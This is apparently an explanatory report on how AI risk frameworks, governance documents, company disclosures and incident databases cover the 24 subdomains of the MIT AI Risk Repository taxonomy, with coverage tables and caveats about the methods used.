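China has replaced its Basic Security Requirements for generative AI, one of the five Chinese documents, with a national standard that took effect in November 2025. Company policies change often too. The 2024 collection contains two versions of OpenAI's usage policies, and the newer one drops the categories for depicting violence and for military use. OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their policies since.

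Updating *AIR 2024* by its original method would require people to reread every changed document. A language model can recheck a large collection with much less human work, provided its classifications are reliable.

### Checking a thousand documents against one taxonomy

Researchers at MIT and at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) applied the MIT repository's Domain Taxonomy to AGORA, CSET's archive of AI laws, regulations, standards and similar documents. They used a language model to assess how far each document covered the taxonomy's 24 subdomains, and created no new risk categories.

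*Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* (Mylius, Slattery and colleagues, 2025) describes a pilot with more than 950 documents. The team compared five language models with six human reviewers on six documents, and chose Claude Sonnet 4.5 to classify the rest. By April 2026 the team had mapped more than 1,000 documents (CSET, *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape*, 2026). The model classifies each document by its legal status, by the risks, industries, types of organisation and stages of AI development it addresses, and by the kinds of AI system it mentions.

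Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability*, set out the scoring rules for risks:

- A score of 1 means that the document does not mention the risk.
- A score of 2 means that it mentions the risk in no more than a few sentences and describes no specific measures against it.
- A score of 3, called "good coverage", means that it describes measures with clear procedures, typically in a paragraph or more.

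The newsletter learnbydoingwithsteven reports in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* that the team previously used a five-point scale. The team switched to three points to make the scores more reliable, and changed the instructions to make the model less overconfident.

The evidence for the model's accuracy is limited. Each reviewer gave 144 risk ratings, but these cover only six documents, which are less than 1% of the collection and cannot represent the variety of bills, standards and agency guidance in AGORA. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which uses a snapshot of the archive from 23 March 2026, describes a systematic validation study as still under way. Meanwhile, the team uses spot checks to find mistakes and improve the tool.

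One serious error known to the team is that the model tends to label a document as covering "governance failure" whenever it discusses governance. Under the scoring rules, a document that sets up an oversight board should count only if it explains how that oversight might fail. On an older page of the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, the team warns readers not to rely on this subdomain's high ranking, and it still reports the same bias in the newer results.

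### The best and least covered risks

The MIT AI Risk Initiative lists the five subdomains that the most AGORA documents cover, and the five that the fewest cover:

| Covered by the most documents | Covered by the fewest documents |
|---|---|
| AI system security vulnerabilities and attacks | AI welfare and rights |
| Governance failure (unreliable) | Multi-agent risks |
| Lack of capability or robustness | Economic and cultural devaluation of human effort |
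| Compromise of privacy | Power centralisation |
| Lack of transparency | Environmental harm |

The same three subdomains ranked lowest in the pilot, so the broad pattern seems fairly stable. Before generative AI became popular, governments already had laws and technical standards for security and privacy, but few had any for interactions between AI agents. The existing laws and standards may make it easier to write new rules on security and privacy.

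The ranking mostly describes the United States because most of AGORA's documents are in English and come from the US federal government. A collection with more Chinese regulations might rank social order and political content higher, although the Domain Taxonomy has no subdomain for threats to state authority. *AIR 2024* could create such a category when the rules contained one, but a project with fixed categories has to place the rule under the nearest heading or leave it out.

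### What large companies acknowledge

Researchers can use the same 24 subdomains to compare governments with companies. In *Unmitigated?*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) studied the world's 100 largest listed companies and a random 100 from the next 900. They collected 539 public documents, including an annual report from every company, and recorded which AI risks each company acknowledged. A language model classified the relevant passages and people reviewed every classification, which is a much stronger check than the one for AGORA.

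Of the 100 largest companies, 32% acknowledged no AI risks. For the largest 1,000, the team estimates the share at 62%, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Five risks account for more than half of all acknowledgements: discrimination, weapons and cyberattacks, fraud and scams, loss of privacy, and the devaluation of human creativity.

Privacy is prominent in both government documents and company disclosures, while power centralisation is rare in both. They differ most on human creativity, which is among the five least covered subjects in AGORA but among the five that companies acknowledge most. This may be because companies write annual reports for investors, and disputes over creative work can cost a company money.

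These disclosures differ from the usage policies in *AIR 2024*, which set rules for customers. A bank that acknowledges AI-assisted fraud is describing a threat to its business, and it may also manage risks that it never mentions in public. The sample leaves out developers that are not publicly traded, which in December 2025 included OpenAI and Anthropic. Among the listed developers of general-purpose AI, 85% acknowledged discrimination but only 15% acknowledged misalignment.

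### Why mentioning a risk is not the same as regulating it

A legislator can mention a risk in a preamble, order a study of it, or require companies to prevent it. All three can count as mentions, though their effects are very different. Zeng and colleagues found 23 risk categories in the EU's two laws when they included recitals, the non-binding passages that explain a law's purpose. When they counted only categories that carry mandatory requirements under the AI Act, seven remained. They also describe the US order as prohibiting the disempowerment of workers, although the sentence they quote sets out how AI "should not" be deployed and does not itself create a penalty.

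A document may also have no legal force. The MIT AI Risk Initiative classifies a large majority of AGORA documents as "hard law", meaning legally binding obligations, but only 43% of these have been enacted. Another 46% are defunct, and the rest are proposals. "Hard law" refers to the type of document, so a bill that failed in committee can qualify.

Hung and colleagues try to separate attention from substance in 684 US federal documents whose last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026. They measure breadth and depth:

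breadth = documents that mention a risk ÷ all documents

depth = documents with good coverage of the risk ÷ documents that mention it

If 200 of the 684 documents mentioned a risk and 50 of those described clear measures against it, its breadth would be 29% and its depth 25%. Actual depth is below 50% for nearly every subdomain. Most documents that mention a risk give it a few sentences at most.

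Depth is a better guide to regulation than breadth, but the depth score partly reflects length. A one-sentence ban on a dangerous use could score 2, while several paragraphs of optional guidance could score 3. The score also does not depend on whether the document became law.

*Most AI Governance Doesn't Govern*, a forum post from April 2026, addresses part of this problem by scoring enforcement separately. Its single author scored 21 laws, voluntary frameworks and company commitments on 29 risks in eight areas. A document scored 0 for an area it did not address, 1 for a mention, 2 for specific provisions and 3 for provisions with enforcement. Of the 168 combinations of document and area, 58% scored 0, 30% scored 1, 10% scored 2 and 2% scored 3. Only about three combinations scored 3, almost all from the EU AI Act and the EU's Digital Services Act.

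The post also includes the company safety policies that *AIR 2024* left out. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy scored an average of 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU AI Act. The Anthropic policy scored only 0.3 on economic risks. These scores are one person's judgements about a small, hand-picked set of documents, so small differences mean little. But they suggest that a company's safety policy can be detailed about controlling a model while barely mentioning its effects on jobs, and that none of its provisions has to be legally enforceable.

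Law can also regulate a risk without mentioning AI. A hospital that gives a child the wrong dose may be liable for negligence even if no statute refers to chatbots. AGORA typically excludes such general laws. Hung and colleagues found that federal AI documents give relatively little attention to healthcare and finance, which experts consider highly vulnerable. They caution, however, that existing rules for those industries may already provide protection. A lawyer checking whether a hospital's chatbot is under-regulated would need to read medical device, privacy and negligence law as well as the documents in AGORA.

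## Measuring which risks the frameworks cover and which they miss

Reviewers can measure how much attention frameworks give a risk by counting entries or by counting documents. Slattery and colleagues report both measures for every category in the Domain Taxonomy:

share of entries = entries coded to the category ÷ all entries coded to the taxonomy

share of documents = documents with at least one entry in the category ÷ all documents with coded entries

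The second measure covers 72 documents because it leaves out the two that yielded no entries. A document needs only one entry on a risk to count as covering it, so a framework with a single line on privacy scores the same as one with a whole chapter.

Risks can rank in a different order by their share of entries than by the share of documents that mention them. Multi-agent risks make up 3% of entries and appear in 7% of documents. Competitive dynamics, the pressure on rival developers to release unsafe systems, makes up only 1% of entries but appears in 21% of documents.

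The published percentages imply about 50 entries on multi-agent risks, and these come from just five documents. One of them, *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025), covers only this subject and divides it into three failure modes (miscoordination, conflict and collusion) and seven risk factors, such as information asymmetries and network effects. That makes ten headings before any subcategories, whereas a less detailed report might have produced two or three entries. By contrast, the roughly 20 entries on competitive dynamics come from about 15 documents.

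Toxic content shows the same effect. It has a larger share of entries than unfair discrimination (8% against 6%) but appears in about half as many documents (33% against 63%), probably because authors who write about it list hate speech, violence and pornography separately. More detailed frameworks also don't necessarily cover more subdomains. *AIR 2024* has 314 categories but covers 11 of the 24 subdomains, the same number as a short ethics framework written at the United Nations.

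The share of documents better indicates how many authors recognise a risk, but the documents are not independent. Weidinger's group wrote three of them, and two of those are each counted in full even though they cover nearly identical sets of 13 subdomains.

### Results by domain

| Domain | Share of entries | Share of documents | Subdomains, with share of documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 78% | Lack of robustness 56%, misalignment 49%, lack of transparency 30%, dangerous capabilities 26%, multi-agent risks 7%, AI welfare 3% |
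| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 19% | 77% | Inequality and job quality 44%, power centralisation 41%, environmental harm 38%, devaluation of human effort 32%, governance failure 27%, competitive dynamics 21% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 73% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm 60%, disinformation and surveillance 51%, fraud and manipulation 37% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 70% | Unfair discrimination 63%, toxic content 33%, unequal performance 16% |
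| Privacy and security | 13% | 67% | Compromise of privacy 56%, security vulnerabilities and attacks 34% |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 52% | Loss of human agency 34%, overreliance 33% |
| Misinformation | 5% | 47% | False information 37%, pollution of the information ecosystem 16% |

The order of the domains partly reflects how many subdomains each one has. The top two have six each, so a framework has six ways to qualify, while misinformation and human-computer interaction have only two each. Privacy and security also has two but still reaches 67%, which is arguably more impressive than the 78% for AI system safety.

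The figures have changed little since the first version, when the collection had 43 documents. FM magazine's *Research uncovers ‘critical’ knowledge gaps in AI governance* reported that AI system safety then appeared in 76% of them, socioeconomic and environmental harms in 73%, and discrimination and toxicity in 71%. None of these shares has moved by more than four percentage points, although the collection has grown by 31 documents. A few more frameworks are therefore unlikely to change the broad pattern, but all the additions could share a bias, for example from the reliance on suggestions from people already in the field.

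### A narrow framework and a broad one

The median framework covers eight of the 24 subdomains. Thirty of the 72 frameworks cover six or fewer, 13 cover more than half, and none covers all 24.

A document with a low coverage score can still be the most useful source on a subject. *Model Evaluation for Extreme Risks*, a 2023 paper by Shevlane and colleagues at Google DeepMind, is one of the narrowest in the collection. It covers two subdomains, one on dangerous capabilities and the other on cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which together make up 8% of the taxonomy. Yet it is among the 20 most cited documents in the collection, and Slattery and colleagues cite it in almost every sentence of their long description of dangerous capabilities.

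The catalogue by Gipiškis and colleagues, written for standards writers, is the broadest framework and covers 20 of 24 subdomains (83%). It lacks entries for unequal performance across groups, pollution of the information ecosystem, the devaluation of human effort, and AI welfare. A company that used it as a checklist would have a good start, but could still miss that its voice assistant works badly for people with some accents.

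Coverage also depends on whether it is measured by domain or by subdomain. Shevlane's paper covers 8% of the subdomains but 29% of the domains, because the two subdomains it covers are in different domains. The average document covers about a third of the subdomains and 67% of the domains. Thirteen documents cover all seven domains, but one of them, a 2025 framework on robots and other AI systems with physical bodies, covers only nine subdomains. A framework that covers every domain can therefore still miss most of the subdomains.

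### When a rarely mentioned risk is a neglected one

Readers often treat low coverage as a sign of neglect, but a risk can have low coverage by one measure and not by another. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (2025), the proceedings of a meeting on openness in AI, recommends the MIT repository for identifying "underrepresented risks" such as AI welfare, and emerging areas like competitive dynamics. An earlier version of the MIT paper also called competitive dynamics relatively underexplored because it made up 1% of entries, but one framework in five mentions it.

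AI welfare is rare by both measures, with about three entries in two documents. But the selection rules exclude papers devoted to the subject. The collection does not include *Taking AI Welfare Seriously*, a 2024 report by Long, Sebo and colleagues, which Slattery and colleagues cite when arguing that AI welfare deserves more attention.

The report by Hammond and colleagues also deals with a single subject, multi-agent risks, and it shows how much including one document can affect the counts. The collection doesn't include Gradient Institute's *New Report Analysing Multi-Agent Risks*, which gives organisations guidance on the same subject. If the team had included one report on AI welfare as detailed as the Hammond report, the share of documents covering AI welfare would have risen only from 3% to 4%, but the number of entries on it might have risen from three to dozens.

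The frameworks may rarely mention multi-agent risks because the topic is new. All five documents that mention them date from 2024 or 2025, making up 16% of the 31 documents from 2024 onwards and none of the 41 earlier ones. Gradient Institute says organisations are only starting to move from single agents to systems of several agents. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *New Report* (2025), which announced the work by Hammond and colleagues, calls for safety research to extend beyond single systems.

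Timing may also explain the low published figure. All five documents joined the repository in April 2025 or later, about when the team seems to have created the multi-agent subdomain. Slattery and colleagues do not report rechecking the first 56 documents for entries that now belong there. If they didn't recheck them, some older entries on multi-agent risks may still be classified under misalignment or lack of robustness. Of the 18 most recent additions, 28% mention multi-agent risks, four times the published figure.

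Two documents mention AI welfare. One is a literature review from 2016 and the other is from 2025, so the topic's newness does not explain why so few documents mention it.

A framework's purpose can also explain what it leaves out. McLean and colleagues' review of the risks of artificial general intelligence covers only four subdomains and omits discrimination and privacy. The omission is not evidence that they consider discrimination unimportant.

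A framework's purpose does not justify every omission, though. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives Meta's safety framework 25% for its coverage of risks from the literature. Meta limits the framework to catastrophic outcomes involving cybersecurity and chemical or biological weapons, which it chose by modelling possible threats. A focus on catastrophe is a good reason to leave out biased hiring software, but not loss of control over an AI system, which could also be catastrophic. The evaluators criticise Meta for not explaining its choice.

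One way to allow for the frameworks' different purposes is to look only at the 13 that cover more than half the subdomains, since these were evidently meant to be broad. They cover 64% of the subdomains on average, so a typical subdomain should appear in about eight of them.

| Subdomain | All 72 documents | The 13 broadest |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance across groups | 16% | 6 (46%) |
| Dangerous capabilities | 26% | 4 (31%) |
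| Multi-agent risks | 7% | 2 (15%) |
| AI welfare | 3% | 1 (8%) |

Unequal performance looks much less neglected on this test, because much of its apparent gap comes from narrow frameworks about other subjects. AI welfare and multi-agent risks remain rare even in the 13 broad frameworks, which is better evidence of a real omission, although the sample is small. The only broad framework that mentions AI welfare is a taxonomy of systemic risks by Uuk and colleagues. Uuk and another of its authors, Slattery, also worked on the MIT repository, so the mention may not be independent evidence that the subject is spreading.

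### How the categories create and remove gaps

The MIT team originally had one subdomain for misalignment and dangerous capabilities, then split it in two. Misalignment now appears in 49% of documents and dangerous capabilities in 26%, so three-quarters of authors seem to overlook dangerous capabilities. If the team merged the two again, the combined subdomain would appear in 51% of documents, because 17 of the 19 documents that cover dangerous capabilities also cover misalignment.

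Merging categories would remove some gaps from the figures without any change in what the documents cover. Every document that covers unequal performance also covers unfair discrimination, so a combined category would appear in 63% of documents, the same share as discrimination has now, and the 16% figure for unequal performance would disappear.

Misinformation's low rank also depends on how the team drew its categories, which put deliberate disinformation under malicious actors. Misinformation appears in 47% of documents, or 68% when the subdomain for disinformation and surveillance is added. The higher figure is an upper limit, because some of the added documents may discuss only surveillance, but it suggests that false information is far from neglected.

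Splitting categories makes coverage look lower. If the Domain Taxonomy divided discrimination by protected characteristic, as *AIR 2024* does, pregnancy discrimination would probably appear in very few documents, and a reader might report it as a gap in the literature. At the other extreme, Golpayegani and colleagues describe the taxonomy of the AI Vulnerability Database, which has only three dimensions: security, ethics and performance. Many frameworks could count as covering all three.

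Putting each entry in only one subdomain also lowers measured coverage. Suppose a framework's only mention of sexual content is an entry about fake images used for blackmail. Coders would probably put it under fraud and manipulation, whose definition mentions humiliating or sexual imagery. The entry would then not count toward the framework's coverage of toxic content or privacy, although it concerns both.

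A risk with no category in the taxonomy is harder to notice than one that few frameworks cover. The collection includes a framework by Coghlan and Parker on how AI harms nonhuman animals, but the taxonomy has no subdomain for animals, so the whole document counts as covering one subdomain, environmental harm. The coverage table therefore doesn't show that the collection includes a framework about animals, or that the other 71 documents may contain little about them.

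### Gaps that other reviews report

The mapping of AGORA's laws and policies also found AI welfare and multi-agent risks to be among the least covered. The MIT AI Risk Initiative cautions that low coverage there may reflect a general lack of attention to these subjects, since AI governance is a fairly new topic. Both projects also use the same 24 subdomains, which makes their agreement weaker evidence, because a narrow or unfamiliar category is likely to be rare in any collection.

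The two collections agree much less about other subjects. Power centralisation appears in 41% of frameworks but is among the five subdomains that the fewest governance documents cover. Lack of transparency appears in only 30% of frameworks but is among the five that the most governance documents cover. Someone looking for neglected risks would therefore get quite different lists from the two collections.

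Galdon Clavell and colleagues provide a more independent comparison because they used their own categories. They matched the eight public categories of the Eticas taxonomy to outside frameworks and standards. Bias, privacy and security each had close matches in ten or more of these documents. Environmental impact had strong matches in fewer of them, mostly those that explicitly address sustainability. Agentic AI, meaning systems that act with some independence, had strong matches only in frameworks written specifically about agents.

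This supports the view that general frameworks have been slow to include agents, but the gap differs slightly from the one in the MIT repository. Eticas's category covers technical risks specific to agents, while the MIT subdomain requires several AI systems to interact. A single agent that deletes a customer's files by mistake would fit Eticas's category but not the MIT subdomain. MIT's coders would probably file that accident under lack of robustness, which appears in 56% of documents and so doesn't look like a gap.

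## Comparing frameworks written by companies, academics and governments

Some gaps in the literature may depend on who wrote it. If companies and universities tend to omit different risks, readers could allow for that when choosing a framework. Most published comparisons by author type cover other documents, such as ethics statements, research papers and reports on new models. However, Slattery and colleagues list each document's author type in one table and the risk subdomains it covers in another, and combining the two gives a rough comparison of the frameworks.

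### Ethics statements

*AI Ethics in the Public, Private, and NGO Sectors* (Schiff, Borenstein and colleagues, 2021) examined 112 documents from 25 countries, published between January 2016 and July 2019. Public bodies wrote 54 of them, companies wrote 26, and non-governmental organisations (NGOs), a group that included universities, wrote 32. Two people separately coded each document on 25 topics, scoring 0 for an absent topic, 1 for a passing mention and 2 for a substantive discussion. They then settled their differences.

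Public bodies covered 16.6 topics on average, NGOs 15.5 and companies 12. Public bodies gave more weight to unemployment and economic growth. NGOs paid more attention than companies to accountability, misinformation and hostile uses of AI. Companies gave relatively high priority to bias and transparency, which they could present as problems with technical solutions.

Length may explain part of the difference, because the company documents averaged 14 pages, compared with 39 for public bodies and 46 for NGOs. Companies also consulted less. About three-quarters of their documents came from a single organisation or a small closed group, while half of those from public bodies came from highly participatory processes. On average, documents from all three sectors discussed the topics they mentioned in similar depth.

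### Research papers

In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) compared what companies and universities study. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 and identified 1,178 as research on safety and reliability. The companies were Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The universities were Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, UC Berkeley and the University of Washington.

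They divided the credit for each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counted as half a paper for OpenAI. They found safety papers by searching titles and abstracts for keywords and then using an OpenAI language model to classify the results. (The paper names three different models in different places.)

Safety and reliability made up 16% of company research and 12% of university research. Company work focused on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while ethics and bias were much more prominent in university research. A separate keyword search covered eight subjects that matter once people are using a system, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. These appeared in 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers.

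Strauss and colleagues conclude that companies severely neglect the risks of deployed systems, but a difference of only two percentage points between companies and universities suggests that universities neglect them nearly as much. The gap also varies by subject. After adjusting for authorship, companies published 8 papers on misinformation and universities published 53. On accuracy, which includes hallucinations and coding errors, companies published 24 and universities 28. Since the universities published more than twice as many papers overall, accuracy made up twice as large a share of the companies' papers.

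The citation figures are less reliable than the paper counts. The dataset is missing OpenAI's main paper on training models to follow instructions, which has about 13,000 citations. For comparison, all the OpenAI generative AI research in the dataset has 17,709 citations in total.

### A comparison of the frameworks

The same approach works for the documents in the MIT repository:

1. Take the author type that Slattery and colleagues give each document.
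2. Leave out the two documents with no coded entries, one from the United Nations, and one written jointly by Shanghai AI Lab and a consultancy. This leaves 39 documents from universities, 15 from companies, 11 from NGOs and five from governments.
3. Calculate each subdomain's share of documents separately for each group.

Weidinger's group at DeepMind wrote three of the company documents, so the last column shows the results without them.

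| | Companies (15) | Universities (39) | Governments (5) | Companies without Weidinger's three (12) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of subdomains | 10.1 | 7.1 | 10.2 | 9.2 |
| Compromise of privacy | 13 (87%) | 19 (49%) | 2 (40%) | 10 (83%) |
| Toxic content | 9 (60%) | 8 (21%) | 3 (60%) | 6 (50%) |
| Unequal performance across groups | 7 (47%) | 4 (10%) | 0 | 4 (33%) |
| Inequality and job quality | 8 (53%) | 14 (36%) | 3 (60%) | 5 (42%) |
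| Misalignment | 4 (27%) | 20 (51%) | 4 (80%) | 3 (25%) |
| Lack of robustness | 5 (33%) | 23 (59%) | 3 (60%) | 5 (42%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 1 (7%) | 8 (21%) | 2 (40%) | 1 (8%) |
| Governance failure | 4 (27%) | 11 (28%) | 0 | 4 (33%) |

Company frameworks are at least as broad as the others, whereas Schiff and colleagues found them narrower. The results probably differ because most of the company documents here are long research papers, while Schiff and colleagues studied official statements and excluded academic research. A company's researchers may discuss risks that its published principles leave out.

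Breadth accounts for some of the differences in the table. Company documents cover about 1.4 times as many subdomains as university documents, so they should mention most risks more often. Multiplying the universities' 36% for inequality and job quality by 1.4 gives about 51%, close to the companies' 53%, so there is little sign that companies give labour special attention or avoid it. However, companies mention toxic content and unequal performance, which are both faults a developer can test for in a product, far more often than their breadth would predict.

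Companies mention misalignment about half as often as universities do, even though they cover more subjects. The samples are small, though, and a gap at least this large would occur about 13% of the time if author type made no difference.

This result also seems to conflict with the finding that companies concentrate on alignment research, partly because Strauss and colleagues use "alignment" much more broadly than the MIT subdomain for misalignment. They include all the fine-tuning that follows a model's initial training, even work that makes a chatbot more helpful. The companies also differ, as seven of the 15 company documents come from Google or Google DeepMind, and none has a first author from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta or Microsoft.

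The individual documents vary a great deal:

- China's standards committee TC260 covers 15 subdomains, including misalignment, competitive dynamics and job quality. It omits power centralisation and environmental harm.
- The UK Government Office for Science covers 12. It includes misalignment and job quality but not privacy or any of the three subdomains for malicious use.
- NIST covers 10, including privacy, weapons and environmental harm. It omits misalignment, competitive dynamics and job quality.
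- IBM covers 16, including job quality and governance failure, but not misalignment, dangerous capabilities or competitive dynamics.
- The insurer Allianz covers seven in a 2018 report. Four are socioeconomic or environmental, and none concerns discrimination or privacy.

The six Google DeepMind documents cover between two and 16 subdomains each, almost as wide a range as in the whole collection. It is therefore hard to predict how much a document covers just from knowing that it comes from DeepMind. Its purpose is a better guide, since the narrowest of the six deals only with extreme risks and the broadest is a general study of the ethics of AI assistants.

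### Problems with the labels and the sample

Many documents have authors or sponsors from several sectors, but each gets one sector label. MLCommons produced two versions of a safety benchmark. The first counts as an NGO document, while the second counts as a company document because the first author of that version worked at NVIDIA. The UK government published the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, which counts as a university document because its lead author is at the Université de Montréal. A catalogue from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, a government agency, counts as an NGO document. Counting the report and the catalogue as government documents would change the government group's result for misalignment from four out of five documents to six out of seven.

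*AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* is the only company document that covers competitive dynamics. It counts as a company document because its first author worked at the start-up Virtue AI, but it also draws on government rules, so it is weak evidence of what companies choose to write about.

The type of AI a document covers also matters. Weidinger's first two papers dealt with language models already in use, while some university papers were specifically about misalignment or artificial general intelligence. Removing three obvious examples (McLean's review, a 2018 review of safety research on artificial general intelligence and a 2023 survey of alignment) lowers the universities' share for misalignment only from 51% to 47%. Other documents may have a less obvious focus, and many don't state what type of AI they cover.

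Publication dates also differ. The Allianz report came out before ChatGPT, and IBM's atlas came out after it. A proper comparison would match documents by year, purpose and type of AI, but 15 company documents are too few to match on all three.

The government group is the least informative. Two of its five documents are British, one is American, one is Chinese and one is a journal article from a German institute for occupational safety. The English-only rule probably excludes many others. None of the five covers governance failure, but this is weak evidence that governments prefer not to discuss their own shortcomings. About 28% of all the documents cover that subdomain, so five chosen at random would all omit it about one time in five.

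### What might explain the differences

Commercial interest could explain why company frameworks rarely mention competitive dynamics, since companies may avoid subjects that could hurt their business. But company researchers show no sign of avoiding power centralisation or environmental harm, which large developers might also cause. Power centralisation appears in 47% of company documents and 31% of university documents, and environmental harm appears in 53% and 33%. These differences are roughly what we would expect, because company documents cover more subjects overall.

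The reports that developers publish with new models provide better evidence of commercial pressure. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 of these reports from 0 to 3 on how fully they described evaluations of seven social impacts. The average score for environmental costs fell from 2.25 for models released in the third quarter of 2022 to 0.18 for those released three years later. Developers had reported them before, so a lack of methods cannot explain the decline. One of the ten people the team interviewed called the environment "a touchy subject" that companies avoid so they don't look bad. Another said that evaluations often go ahead only if they help sell a product, affect business metrics or satisfy a regulator.

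Reuel and colleagues also found that universities do little better when they release models. University reports averaged 0.77, compared with 0.56 for both companies and non-profits and 0.36 for governments. Developers with nothing to sell also score below 1, so commercial interest cannot be the only reason for thin reporting. Interviewees also mentioned a shortage of staff and of good evaluation methods.

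In the study, developers' own reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64. This is not a fair comparison of the two kinds of author, because the team found outside evaluations by searching for work on the seven impacts but included developers' reports whether or not they discussed those impacts.

To isolate the effect of commercial interest, a researcher could check whether authors list different risks after moving between universities and companies. Early drafts would be even more useful because they could show what a company removed before publication.

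A public body's legal mandate could also affect which risks its document covers, since public bodies usually write about what they have been asked to examine. In 2023, two parts of the UK government published reports on frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. The Government Office for Science report covers 12 subdomains and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology report covers eight, with five in common. Only the first report covers environmental harm, and only the second covers cyberattacks and weapons. This suggests that "government" is too broad a category to predict much about a document's coverage. Testing the effect of mandates would require the instructions given to each body, ideally with documents from before and after those instructions changed.

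Companies may write more about toxic content and privacy leaks because they see how people use their products. Strauss and colleagues point out that companies hold the records of users' conversations and safety incidents, while outside researchers have to rely on news reports and a few public collections of chats. *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), an interview study on research with human participants, also stresses the value of companies' data and skilled researchers, although some interviewees preferred universities for their neutrality and ethical oversight.

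A company may know about a risk and still leave it out of its framework. NVIDIA's safety framework refers to several incident databases and outside reports, and covers cyberattacks, weapons, persuasion and large-scale discrimination. Yet *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* criticises it for omitting loss of control and AI systems that do AI research on their own. To test whether expertise affects the choice of risks more than the employer does, a study could compare authors from different sectors who have the same training and access to data. If they list the same risks, expertise probably matters more.

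Funding is harder to see, because an academic with a company grant still counts as a university author. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) shows how researchers might study it. The study found industry ties in 49% of published research on social media. Those ties were unusually common in work on why users share misinformation and rare in work on how the platforms operate. Companies steering attention towards users would produce this pattern, but the study could not show that funding caused it. Companies may instead support people who already study subjects they like.

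*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) describes a dataset that records AI authors' employers and the funders they acknowledge, and distinguishes company money from public money. Researchers could collect the same details for the MIT documents and compare company-funded academics with publicly funded ones. To show that funding changed what people wrote, they would also need to compare each author's work before and after a grant.

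## Comparing what the literature discusses with reported incidents

Frameworks show which risks their authors thought worth listing, but not which harms are happening. To compare the two, researchers use collections of reported incidents.

### The AI Incident Database and the MIT tracker

The best-known collection is the AI Incident Database, maintained by the Responsible AI Collaborative. Paeth and colleagues, who work on it, say it was partly inspired by the public catalogue that gives each software vulnerability a single agreed identity. Anyone can submit a news article, court filing or other report. Editors check submissions and group all reports of the same event into one incident. Incidents include near misses, such as Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. Editors keep a separate category, "issues", for dangers that have not yet led to an event.

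Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, counted 1,460 incidents in the database and 5,866 submissions. Of the submissions, 84% came from 123 named contributors. Most of these contributors passed on articles they had read about incidents rather than searching systematically.

Classifying incidents by hand is slow. When the database held about 750 incidents, annotators had applied CSET's taxonomy of harms to only 214. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* instead uses Mylius's language-model tool to code about 1,600 incidents by cause and domain and to rate the severity of 13 kinds of harm for each. Mylius added severity ratings partly because the Domain Taxonomy has no categories for physical injury, financial loss or property damage. The initiative warns that some of the tool's classifications probably differ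 from experts', so small differences between categories mean little.

### Incidents and entries side by side

*The AI Model Risk Catalog* (Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues, 2025) compared incidents directly with the MIT repository. The researchers had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, classify each of the 869 incidents recorded by January 2025 three times, and kept the categories it chose at least twice. The AI Incident Database also publishes classifications from Mylius's tool for 988 incidents. It shows only the five largest domains, and the other two account for the remaining 40 incidents.

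The table compares both sets of incidents with the current repository. The last column uses Rao's figures because they separate all seven domains:

ratio = share of incidents ÷ share of repository entries

| Domain | Repository entries | 988 incidents (Mylius's tool) | 869 incidents (Rao and colleagues) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misinformation | 5% | 11% | 13% | 2.6 |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 14% | 22% | 27% | 1.9 |
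| Malicious actors and misuse | 16% | 29% | 22% | 1.4 |
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 26% | 26% | 24% | 0.9 |
| Privacy and security | 13% | 8% | 8% | 0.6 |
| Human-computer interaction | 7% | 4%, combined with the next row | 2% | 0.3 |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 19% | See row above | 4% | 0.2 |

Misinformation is the most over-represented domain in the incidents, with a ratio of 2.6 (13 ÷ 5). Socioeconomic and environmental harms are the most under-represented, with a ratio of 0.2 (4 ÷ 19). The ratio for malicious use is 1.4 on Rao's figures and 1.8 on those from Mylius's tool, so the result depends partly on which model did the coding and when.

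Some of the gap for misinformation may also come from the coding, because people classified the repository's entries while a language model classified the incidents. When Rao and colleagues tested GPT-4o on entries that people had already coded, it chose the same domain 83% of the time. Its most common errors were to put entries that people had coded elsewhere under malicious use (32 cases) or misinformation (26 cases), and incidents are over-represented in both domains. The test used an earlier version of the repository with 967 entries, 6% of them under misinformation, and those 26 errors alone could have raised that share to about 9%. If GPT-4o made similar errors with incidents, they would explain part of the difference between 6% and 13%, but probably not all of it.

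AI system safety has an overall ratio of 0.9, but the ratio varies widely within the domain. Of the domain's 261 incidents, 253 are failures of capability or robustness, such as a warehouse robot that burst a can of bear spray and injured workers. These failures make up 26% of all 988 incidents but only 8% of repository entries, a ratio of about 3. The rest of the domain, which includes misalignment and dangerous capabilities, accounts for 18% of entries but only eight incidents.

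Malicious-use incidents are similarly unevenly distributed. Fraud and manipulation account for 193 of the 283, and disinformation and surveillance for another 84. That leaves at most six for cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, which 60% of frameworks mention.

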